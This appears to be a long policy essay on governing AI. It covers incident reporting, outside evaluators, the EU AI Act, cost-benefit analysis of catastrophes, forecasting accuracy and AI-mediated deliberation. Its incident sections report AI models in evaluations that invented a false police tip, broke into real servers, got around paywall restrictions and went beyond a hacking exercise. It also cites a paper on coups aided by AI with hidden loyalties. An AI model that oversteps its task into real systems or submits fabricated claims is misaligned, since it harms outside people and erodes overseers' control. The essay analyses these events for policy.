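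Giving an outside body the power to stop deployment would also help prevent honest mistakes. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, note that, all else being equal, whoever most underestimates the danger of a system is most likely to deploy it. Suppose five companies each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If their errors are independent, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one company makes the mistake. Sharing test results would reduce this risk.

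### Whether to report an incident

On 18 July 2026 one of Anthropic's smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The company had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page didn't include one.

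The police website marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police learned of the incident only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this case, as well as others in which models exploited a software flaw to run commands on outside servers, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

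More serious incidents earlier in the year show how much of the problem was that Anthropic did not know what Claude had done. After OpenAI's July disclosure prompted it to search its own records (Fortune, 2026), Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and found three in which Claude had reached the open internet and broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, the company found a fourth break-in, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as severe.

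Anthropic didn't know for about seven months that its model had broken into someone else's computers. It found the first three cases because a competitor had admitted to a similar case of its own, and the fourth because it was preparing to show its records to an outsider. This is good evidence that compulsory reporting would help, since companies can learn what to look for from each other's reports.

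Existing rules would have done little here. SB-53, which California passed in 2025, requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. This deadline doesn't make companies discover incidents sooner, and it may even discourage them from looking. The law also covers only grave incidents, such as those involving death, injury or a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so a false tip in a spam folder wouldn't count. A better rule would require companies to monitor their models' actions, which would help them find incidents, and would treat them leniently if they reported promptly. Leniency would make them less tempted to keep quiet, since a company that reports an incident bears the embarrassment while everyone else learns from it.

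### Whether to let outsiders test

Outside testers find things that companies miss or would prefer not to publish. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and that its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute published its findings on 4 August.

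The British government could do this because it employed people who knew how to run the test. But the institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice at the time and no longer is. Expert public testers can cause accidents too, so they should have to report their own.

Anthropic later commissioned METR to investigate its incidents independently. SecurityWeek reported that METR would have wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. That is a real concession, but Anthropic chose the investigator and agreed to the terms. An evaluator that depends on companies to invite it has a reason to soften its criticism, and a law guaranteeing access would remove that reason.

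Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed the company had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

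Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. The dismissals were a failure of incentives if, as the researchers say, the company punished people for telling an evaluator what it needed to know. But OpenAI may have had a legitimate reason to protect its secrets. In either case, it would help to have a law that specifies what employees may tell an accredited evaluator and lets an independent body hear disputes before a dismissal takes effect. The researchers also feared that the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement inside the company. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because other employees can't check it either.

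### Whether to make rules

The European Union has gone furthest in giving a public authority power over general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web explained that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The Commission can use evaluations to learn about the models, and the threat of fines gives providers a reason to comply. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

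These powers may not apply to testing, the stage at which the 2026 accidents happened. Reuters reported in December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission might open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI that month over the escapes from test environments. But some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026).

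The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A court may have to decide whether a simulated exercise becomes real-world testing if someone mistakenly leaves it connected to the internet. The exemption makes sense if a model can do harm only after its release, which was a reasonable assumption for most software but is now wrong for AI agents. If the lawyers are right, the Commission has the expertise and can impose penalties, but it lacks authority over some of the riskiest activity, and only a change in the law can give it that authority.

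### Whether to intervene in an emergency

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had helped each of them find weaknesses in encryption that the internet relies on. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies said that they had told the US government before the public, that there was no immediate threat to the public, and that newer US standards were unaffected. They withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. Three days earlier the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to those standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

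This case involved no obvious failure of knowledge or incentives. The companies use the same kinds of encryption as everyone else, so they had a selfish reason to get the problem fixed. Governments had specialists who could check the claim and agencies whose advice network operators follow. A government without these would have had to trust the companies or ignore them.

The case is a less reassuring model for other emergencies. A company that finds a dangerous capability in its best-selling product has a much weaker reason to tell anyone. The NSA also breaks other countries' codes, so some of the first people to learn of the weaknesses might have wanted to exploit them. Whether an early warning to a capable agency makes the world safer depends on what the agency intends to do with it.

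### Capable institutions with bad aims

Most of the reforms above make institutions more competent, which helps them achieve whatever aims they have. If those aims are bad or narrow, better governance in this sense does more harm, as with I.G. Farben, a well-run company that used slave labor at Auschwitz.

The Effective Institutions Project, a group that works on improving decisions in powerful organisations, distinguishes between an institution coming to care about more of the people its decisions affect and getting better at reaching its existing goals. The group warns that the second change can benefit the institution and harm everyone else. It also suggests that when an organisation's culture disregards its official mission, reformers should judge its goals by its behaviour. For example, if an AI company's charter promises to benefit humanity but its managers promote people for meeting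 release dates, better decision-making would help it release models sooner.

A general improvement in competence is worth having only if good institutions hold enough of the power. As a rough calculation, suppose a reform makes every institution slightly more capable. If a good institution does as much good with the extra skill as an equally powerful bad one does harm, the reform helps when good institutions hold more than half the power. But destroying is often easier than protecting. If the bad institution does three times as much harm as the good one does good, good institutions must hold more than three-quarters of the power for the reform to help.

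Tomasik worries about armies using better forecasting. A defence ministry that forecasts a rival's AI progress more accurately might learn that the rival is far behind and that there is time to test its own systems, or it might learn that the rival is close and rush. Even learning that the rival is far behind could do harm if the ministry wants to dominate the rival and now knows that it can.

A capable state or company might also use AI to seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people seizing power have always needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. If AI systems can do their work, a leader no longer needs them. The paper identifies three conditions that would make a coup easier: AI systems loyal to particular leaders, hidden loyalties built into a system, and exclusive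 access to the most powerful capabilities.

The power to block training carries this danger. A government with that power, and with evaluators inside every leading company, would know which systems were strongest and could stop all but its favourite. A reform that lowers the risk of an accident could therefore raise the risk of tyranny. The Pentagon and Anthropic are already in court after a dispute over government use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons.

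### Checks, aims and the choice of institution

One reply is to divide the power. The agency that can halt a training run should not be able to use the model, and a company should be able to challenge a halt in court. Legislators from more than one party could receive the same test results as ministers. Outside auditors could check models for hidden loyalties, and several branches of government could have access to the strongest systems, so that no branch has a monopoly. The case for these checks is persuasive for ordinary times, but the checks are weaker in an emergency, when leaders can plead urgency. They also depend on judges and legislators, who act much more slowly than AI systems.

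Reformers can also choose whom to help. The Effective Institutions Project proposes estimating what a specific reform would do at a given institution, including the chance that it makes things worse or crowds out a better reform. By this approach, training the staff of a safety institute is likely to do more good than training the planners of an offensive cyber command. Choosing whom to help is less effective when the method is easy to copy. A cyber command can use a forecasting technique that a safety institute publishes, whereas a right of access for evaluators helps only evaluators.

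Some reforms inherently favour good aims. Incident reporting and protections for dissenters make it harder to keep secrets, and a group planning to seize power needs secrecy more than a group trying to prevent an accident does. These reforms look safer to pursue than a general increase in administrative skill, although nobody has measured the difference.

### Representing future people

Other reforms are meant to change governments' aims directly. Tyler John and William MacAskill argue in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021) that governments neglect future generations, who cannot vote and will probably far outnumber the people alive today. They propose research bodies inside government to study long-term trends, assessments of how new laws would affect future generations, citizens' assemblies that consider the interests of future people, and a legislative chamber that represents them.

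Weaker versions already exist. Founders Pledge cites future-focused government bodies in Finland, Singapore and the United Kingdom, and suggests commissioners or parliamentary committees for future generations. It expects such representatives to give politicians a reason to manage catastrophic risks. But it is uncertain how much short-termism harms the long-term future, or how much reform would change policy.

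A representative of future people might not improve decisions about AI. Future people can't correct or dismiss anyone who claims to speak for them. One representative could argue that they would want AI delayed until it is safe, and another that they would want its benefits as early as possible. A new legislative chamber to represent them would also take a long time to create, and advanced AI may well arrive first.

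Shulman and Thornley think reformers should ask governments to apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes. Longtermism, the view that the long-run future matters enormously, can justify extreme sacrifices today for a tiny reduction in extinction risk. Voters would not accept those sacrifices, so a democratic government can't base its policy on longtermism. But governments already use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on saving lives, and a catastrophe would kill people who are alive now. Shulman and Thornley argue that applying this analysis consistently to catastrophes would lead to much more spending on prevention, and would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy.

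They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3 per cent chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war. Together, these imply at least a 17 per cent risk of a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills at least five billion people. Spread evenly, that is 1.85 per cent per decade. Since the world population is under nine billion, each American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe is at least five-ninths of that figure. After a small adjustment for people who will die of other causes first, the risk is about 1 per cent in the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

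Spreading the risk evenly over time now looks too optimistic for AI. If half of Ord's AI risk falls in the next ten years, each American faces a risk of about 2.6 per cent from AI alone. All these figures rest on judgement, because no catastrophe of this size has happened. But Shulman and Thornley point out that the estimates needn't be accurate, since it is often enough that the risk exceeds some low value.

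There are about 340 million Americans, and US agencies commonly value preventing one death at over $10 million. If a programme cut the 1 per cent risk that all of them die by a tenth, it would prevent 340,000 deaths in expectation, worth about $3.4 trillion. It would therefore pass a cost-benefit test even if it cost a trillion dollars. But it is hard to know whether a given programme would cut the risk by a tenth or not at all.

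This reform is more achievable than a new chamber of parliament because the method is already in use and the benefits go to people who can vote. Shulman and Thornley leave a smaller role for longtermism. Its supporters can try to persuade the public to pay for things that mainly help later generations, such as refuges from which civilisation could recover after a disaster, and governments should fund these when people are willing to pay.

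Cost-benefit analysis mainly helps when officials don't know what a policy is worth. A minister facing an election next year may read that a programme is worth three times its cost and still prefer a tax cut. An American analysis that counts only American lives also leaves out about 96 per cent of the people at risk, so it will undervalue prevention. It might favour racing to build an AI system if officials expect a rival to build the same system anyway and think coming second would be very harmful. It would then favour waiting only if the rival could credibly promise to wait too.

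## Does better forecasting lead to better decisions?

A cost-benefit analysis of an AI policy requires probabilities, and since about 2010 researchers have learned to produce noticeably more accurate ones. US intelligence agencies paid for much of that research and then made almost no use of the results, so better forecasts don't lead to better decisions on their own.

### How to score a forecast

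In a forecasting tournament, the organisers write questions with a deadline and a clear test for the answer, such as whether North Korea will test a nuclear weapon before 1 July. Participants give probabilities and can usually revise them as news comes in. After the deadline, the organisers score everyone's forecasts.

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 70 per cent scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25. If it doesn't happen, the 70 per cent forecast scores 0.49.

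This rule rewards honesty. Someone who believes the probability is p but reports f expects a score of

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is lowest when f equals p. A person who believes 70 per cent and reports it expects a score of 0.21. If the same person reports 90 per cent to sound decisive, the expected score rises to 0.25, which is what anyone gets for answering 50 per cent to everything.

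A prediction market gets probabilities from trading. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and sells for 60 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is 75 per cent expects to gain 15 cents by buying, and buying pushes the price up. The price is therefore a rough estimate of the probability. *The knowability of the future*, an analysis of about one million market contracts, found that events priced at a given probability happened about that often. But EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reported that forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, and those are the areas where governments most need help.

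### The intelligence tournaments

The best-known tournaments ran from 2011 to 2015. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, paid several research teams to recruit forecasters and find the best way to combine their answers to questions about world politics. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won.

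Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, attribute the project's success to three methods. Training taught people to resist common biases and to start from base rates (how often similar events have happened). Working in teams improved accuracy further. The project also identified "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records, and gave their answers more weight.

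Over the same period the agencies ran their own prediction market on a classified network, using points instead of money. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) reports that the Good Judgment Project beat this market by 25 to 30 per cent. If the market's average Brier score had been 0.20, the project's would have been about 0.14 to 0.15 (lower is better). The 25 to 30 per cent figure comes from an interview with Tetlock, who had an obvious interest in the result. It also compares the project with volunteers who chose which questions to trade on and weren't necessarily the agencies' specialists on each subject.

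### The market against written analysis

In 2018 two researchers published a test of whether the classified market forecast more accurately than the agencies' ordinary work. They took 99 forecasts from 41 reports that the agencies regarded as high-quality. The reports expressed likelihood in words instead of numbers, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability each forecast implied. On average, the market's probabilities missed the outcome by 30 percentage points and the readers' estimates by 42.

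Traders in the market had more recent news because each question opened at least 13 days after the report came out. But when the readers adjusted their estimates for later events, their average error fell only to 39 points.

Another researcher reanalysed the data and disputed the result. The readers had written down their own forecasts before they opened the reports, and probably couldn't ignore them. Readers who were better forecasters also extracted better forecasts from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five readers. The forecasts that readers made alone were about as accurate as the market's. The experiment may mostly have measured how hard it is to turn a written report into a numerical forecast.

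This criticism is convincing, and it means nobody knows how much more accurate the market was than the agencies' experts. But whoever was more accurate, the data also show a problem for the agencies, because readers sometimes disagreed widely about what the same report implied. On 22 of the 83 questions that more than one reader answered, their estimates differed by 50 points or more. Two ministers could read one of these reports and form opposite impressions of the danger without realizing it.

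### Why the agencies didn't use the forecasts

The classified market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited it in its lifetime. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals to find out why, and counted how many gave answers that fit each of five possible explanations.

| Explanation | Share of interviewees | Typical complaint |
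|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts gain nothing by using the forecasts, and no office is responsible for them |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision-makers don't see how to act on a probability |
| Doubts about accuracy | 48% | Analysts and their readers don't know the track record |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts have no time to try a new platform |
| Lack of transparency | 8% | People distrust a method they can't follow |

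Some analysts had reason to avoid the market because it gave junior and senior analysts' views equal weight and recorded who had been wrong. One interviewee had assumed that the market's users were bored people without real jobs.

Although more interviewees mentioned bureaucratic politics, Samotin and colleagues conclude that the most important step is to interest senior officials. If an under-secretary asked to see the crowd's forecast in every report, analysts would have a reason to include it. The market's history fits this explanation. The National Intelligence Council took over the market for a time, then returned it to IARPA, whose leaders thought running a finished system wasn't their job. The market's funding ran out in 2020.

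These are insiders' opinions, and the researchers found most of the interviewees through their contacts in forecasting. People who like a method may be quicker to blame the bureaucracy than the method. Even so, several interviewees criticised the forecasts. One thought the forecasts' designers had tried to make intelligence more accurate instead of more useful, and had chosen questions because the answers were easy to measure.

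A rule requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them could partly substitute for an under-secretary who takes an interest in forecasts. Sixty per cent of the interviewees supported such a rule, while opponents expected analysts to treat it as a formality. An AI regulator could adopt a similar rule for decisions to approve a model. The requirement to explain disagreement looks like the valuable part, since it is harder to satisfy without thinking.

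The British government has its own platform, Cosmic Bazaar, where people state probabilities directly instead of trading. Ciocca and colleagues call it a success and think it shows that American agencies could do better. They recommend using direct forecasts instead of a market, putting the platform in a central office, and including explicit percentages in the standards for written analysis. Direct forecasts are easier to give, which probably helps. But in America, people's complaints that the platform was hard to use were minor, so copying the British format without finding a senior sponsor might change little. A platform can also be popular with officials without affecting what ministers do.

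### AI forecasters

Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question. AI systems can now do similar work far more cheaply, and have improved quickly. *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the main public test of AI forecasting, found that expert human forecasters clearly beat the best language model on a sample of 200 questions.

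By July 2026 AI systems had probably closed the gap with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced the result in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Half of the test's questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and similar platforms. The best AI system, from Cassi AI, was the first to rank above the typical superforecaster on the market questions. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41 per cent of the time. The result is consistent with parity but doesn't prove it, and the institute presented it that way.

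Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the tournament project and sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single round in July 2024. Participants worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, and AI developers have had two years since then to improve. The company had earlier complained in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the test uses only yes-or-no questions and doesn't examine skill at choosing useful questions. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to make these criticisms, but the institute itself acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

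Another objection is that the forecasters see a recent price for each market question, so a system can do fairly well by copying it. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that copying the price scores about 71 on the test's scale, where 100 is perfect and always answering 50 per cent scores 50. The institute's own baseline models score about 52 without the price and 68 with it, so they would score higher by copying it exactly. Cassi's system scores 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6.

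Dominus also tested 527 entries against the price they had seen. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is needed because, among hundreds of entries, a few will look good by luck. Dominus estimated that about two would beat the price by luck alone, and two did, Cassi's system and the superforecasters. But other people had singled out both before Dominus ran the test, so it is reasonable to judge them without the correction. Judged that way, both add some information beyond the price.

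The superforecasters also saw the market prices, so copying those prices doesn't undermine the claim of parity. But it limits how far the result applies to decisions about AI. If a company wants to know whether an unreleased model will misbehave outside the laboratory, there is no market price to start from.

Live contests avoid the problem of the old human baseline. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a series in which professionals and AI systems answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the early 2026 round, which had 99 scored questions. Ten professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it together. The AI systems forecast in the last hour and a half, without seeing the professionals' answers.

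In the second quarter of 2025 a team of the ten best AI systems scored −20 against the professionals. On a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to giving the actual outcome a probability of 57 per cent when the professionals give it 70. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026), published in December, reported scores of −1.25 for spring 2026 and −0.26 for the summer. The summer score is equivalent to 69.8 per cent against 70, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance.

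This is the best evidence of parity, because the people were current, skilled and able to work together. It is also stronger evidence than tests on questions whose answers are already public. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) warned that many earlier claims of parity relied on such tests and that live contests hadn't reliably reproduced the results. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argued in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), when AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest.

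Decisions usually require conditional forecasts, which are harder to make than ordinary ones. For example, a company deciding when to release a model needs to know how likely a serious incident is by June if it releases the model in March, and how likely one is if it waits. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters.

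Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a company deciding whether to release a model. Companies tend to release the models that look safe and hold back the ones that worry them, so incidents may be rare after early releases even though releasing a worrying model early would be dangerous. The company needs to know what each choice would cause, but it can observe only the result of the choice it makes. The institute is studying this problem with a computer strategy game, because researchers can replay a game from the same point and change a single move.

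### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have done worse on AI than their general record suggests. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts estimated the risks posed by AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. The answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the predictions with those answers.

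Four of the questions concerned AI's performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts gave them 24.6 per cent. The largest miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent, so their Brier scores on the question were about 0.95 and 0.84.

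Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no sign that it beat extending the trend. People with better short-run scores held no consistent view about the long-run risks. A minister can therefore learn very little from a superforecaster's good record about whether to trust that person's estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100.

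More recent forecasts have often been too low as well. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in the industry and superforecasters. In April and May 2026 it asked them to forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. AI had already made more than four-fifths of the progress that the experts expected by December.

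In an earlier LEAP survey, the median expert predicted a best score of 14 per cent for 2026 on a hard programming test. GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, as the institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

Mathematics surprised forecasters again. In LEAP's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Each problem carries a million-dollar prize. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance of AI solving one that year. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was solved in November with the help of Anthropic's model Claude, according to a report in The Verge quoted in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Events with a 5 per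 cent chance do happen, so one miss proves little, but a run of misses in the same direction suggests a bias.

Some forecasts of AI progress have been fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts were about right on two tests of AI ability and fairly close on two others. The exception was a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The review suggests that some forecasters hadn't extended the existing trend and had relied too much on their sense that the test was hard.

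Anyone planning for AI should probably assume that recent trends will continue unless there is a good reason to expect a slowdown. LEAP's median expert expects AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work around 2050, if it arrives this century. There is some reason to suspect that this date is too late, because AI has quickly overtaken the same panel's short-run forecasts. But the definition is demanding, and AI would have to do more than perform well on tests to meet it.

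### What a forecast is worth

A forecast can improve a decision only if some probability it might give would change that decision. One interviewee told Samotin and colleagues that most major foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20 or 40 per cent. The difference matters to a particular choice only if the decision-maker would switch options at a probability somewhere between the two.

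Suppose a company can release an AI system now or delay it for testing, which is certain to find and fix any dangerous fault. Releasing the system now does 100 units of harm if it has such a fault, while delay always does 10 units of harm. If the probability of a fault is p, the expected harm from releasing now is 100p, so the company should delay if p is above 10 per cent.

The company currently believes that p is 4 per cent, so it plans to release, at an expected cost of 4 units. It could first buy one of two forecasts:

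- **A narrow forecast** will put the probability at either 2 or 6 per cent, with equal chances. Both answers are below 10 per cent, so the company will release whatever it learns. The forecast is worth nothing to this decision, however accurate it is.
- **A wide forecast** has a 90 per cent chance of putting the probability at 1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of putting it at 31 per cent. The average is still 4 per cent. But if the answer is 31 per cent, the company will delay and pay 10 units instead of an expected 31. It saves 21 units one time in ten, so the forecast is worth 2.1 units.

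Knowing for certain whether the fault exists would be worth 3.6 units, because the company would then delay only in the 4 per cent of cases where it needed to. This is the most that any forecast could be worth for this decision.

In this example, the company should delay whether the forecast is 20 or 40 per cent. If the loss from delay were 30 units, the switching point would be 30 per cent, and the company should delay at 40 per cent but not at 20. An agency that commissions forecasts should therefore first ask decision-makers for their switching points, then choose questions whose answers could fall on either side of those points.

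Bad incentives can make a good forecast worthless. Suppose the company would bear only 20 of the 100 units of harm and the public would bear the rest. A company that counts only its own losses will then delay only if the probability of a fault is above 50 per cent. A forecast of 31 per cent no longer changes its decision, so the wide forecast is worthless to everyone. Making the company liable for all the harm would restore the forecast's value, even if its accuracy stayed the same.

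A biased forecast can also be worse than none. Take a more cautious company that believes, correctly, that the chance of a fault is 12 per cent. Without advice, it would delay and lose 10 units. If it trusts a forecaster who puts the chance at 4 per cent, it will release the system and face an expected loss of 12. Forecasters who underestimate what AI can do may make this kind of mistake, because a fault is more dangerous in a more capable system.

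## Can better public discussion improve decisions about AI?

Suppose a legislator must vote on a law that makes AI companies wait 90 days before using a much stronger model. A forecast can estimate the probability of an AI accident, but not how much delay the public would accept to prevent one. Ordinary opinion polls are a poor guide to this because most respondents have never considered the delay's benefits and drawbacks. It would help to know what voters would think after a discussion that presented both sides. If that discussion reached enough voters, it would also change the legislator's incentives, because more people would notice a bad vote.

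### Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, measures how opinions change when people have time and information. Organisers survey a random sample of the population, then give participants briefing materials with the arguments for and against each proposal. The participants discuss the proposals in small moderated groups, question a panel of experts, and answer the survey again. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, reports that these polls usually involve 200 to 500 people and that about 70 per cent of participants change their views when they believe their voice matters.

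People might change their minds because of the news, so good studies also survey a control group that doesn't deliberate. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes polls of this kind in six middle-income countries. Participants spent about ten hours over two days considering proposals for dealing with drug-resistant infections. Software moderated the video discussions, which were held in groups of eight to ten. It managed the queue to speak, prompted quiet members and intervened when someone was uncivil.

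A citizens' assembly also selects its members at random, but it ends with recommendations instead of a second survey. A large assembly has about 100 members and meets for about 20 days, according to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026). Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) note in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* that assemblies have led to better decisions in some studies and worse ones in others, and that opinions sometimes converge and sometimes polarise.

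### The Habermas Machine

An AI mediator is a language model used to draft statements that a divided group can agree on. The best-tested one is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler and colleagues, mostly Google DeepMind employees, tested it on 5,734 people in Britain. Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

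Each member spends five minutes writing an opinion in private. One language model then writes many candidate statements for the group. Another model uses each member's opinion to predict how that person would rank the statements, and the machine combines the predictions in a simulated election, with a voting rule that keeps nearly identical statements from splitting the vote. The members then rank the leading statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner, again in private. The machine uses the criticisms to write new statements, and the members vote once more.

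The researchers compared the machine with people by forming 75 groups of six and picking one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators received training and earned a bonus for statements the group liked best. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. That is a modest lead over amateurs, and professional mediators might have done better. The machine wrote longer statements, but members still agreed with them more after the researchers corrected for length.

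Criticism improved the statements. Members preferred the revised version to the original about two-thirds of the time. A further experiment tested whether they preferred it only because they had put effort into it. The machine wrote some of the new statements without being given the criticisms, and members ranked those lower.

The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, which is 60 points if four members agree with a proposal and one disagrees. The gap grew by about eight points on average. When one person in a group of five changes sides, the gap moves by 40 points, so the result amounts to roughly one person changing sides in every five discussions. Agreement did not grow in other groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. Mediation therefore seems to matter, but the mediator may not need to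 be a machine, because opinions converged by a similar amount when the human mediator's statement won.

A machine designed to win approval could favour the majority. To check for this, the researchers used software to place each opinion and statement on a scale between the two sides. In divided groups, minorities made up 29 per cent of members on average, and their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. That weight rose to 0.36 after the criticisms. Members' own opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

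A representative sample of 200 people then used the machine in three weekly one-hour sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter Britain rose from 39 to 51 per cent, while views on Brexit did not change. The sessions included no expert testimony, and the machine does not check facts. If a group starts out wrong about what an AI system can do, it may agree on a well-written statement that repeats the error.

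### Is agreement the right aim?

Zaghouani summarises Volpe's objection that building a machine to maximise agreement may defeat the purpose of deliberation, which is to let people reason together freely and speak for themselves. Habermas did not argue that deliberation should aim at consensus. A group may approve a phrase that hides a conflict over values, and its members may not be able to tell whose views shaped the wording.

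Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) reply in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that common ground need not mean agreement on the answer. A statement can record where a group agrees and disagrees, which gives the group an agenda for a vote or a negotiation. People may also accept an outcome they dislike because they think the process was fair.

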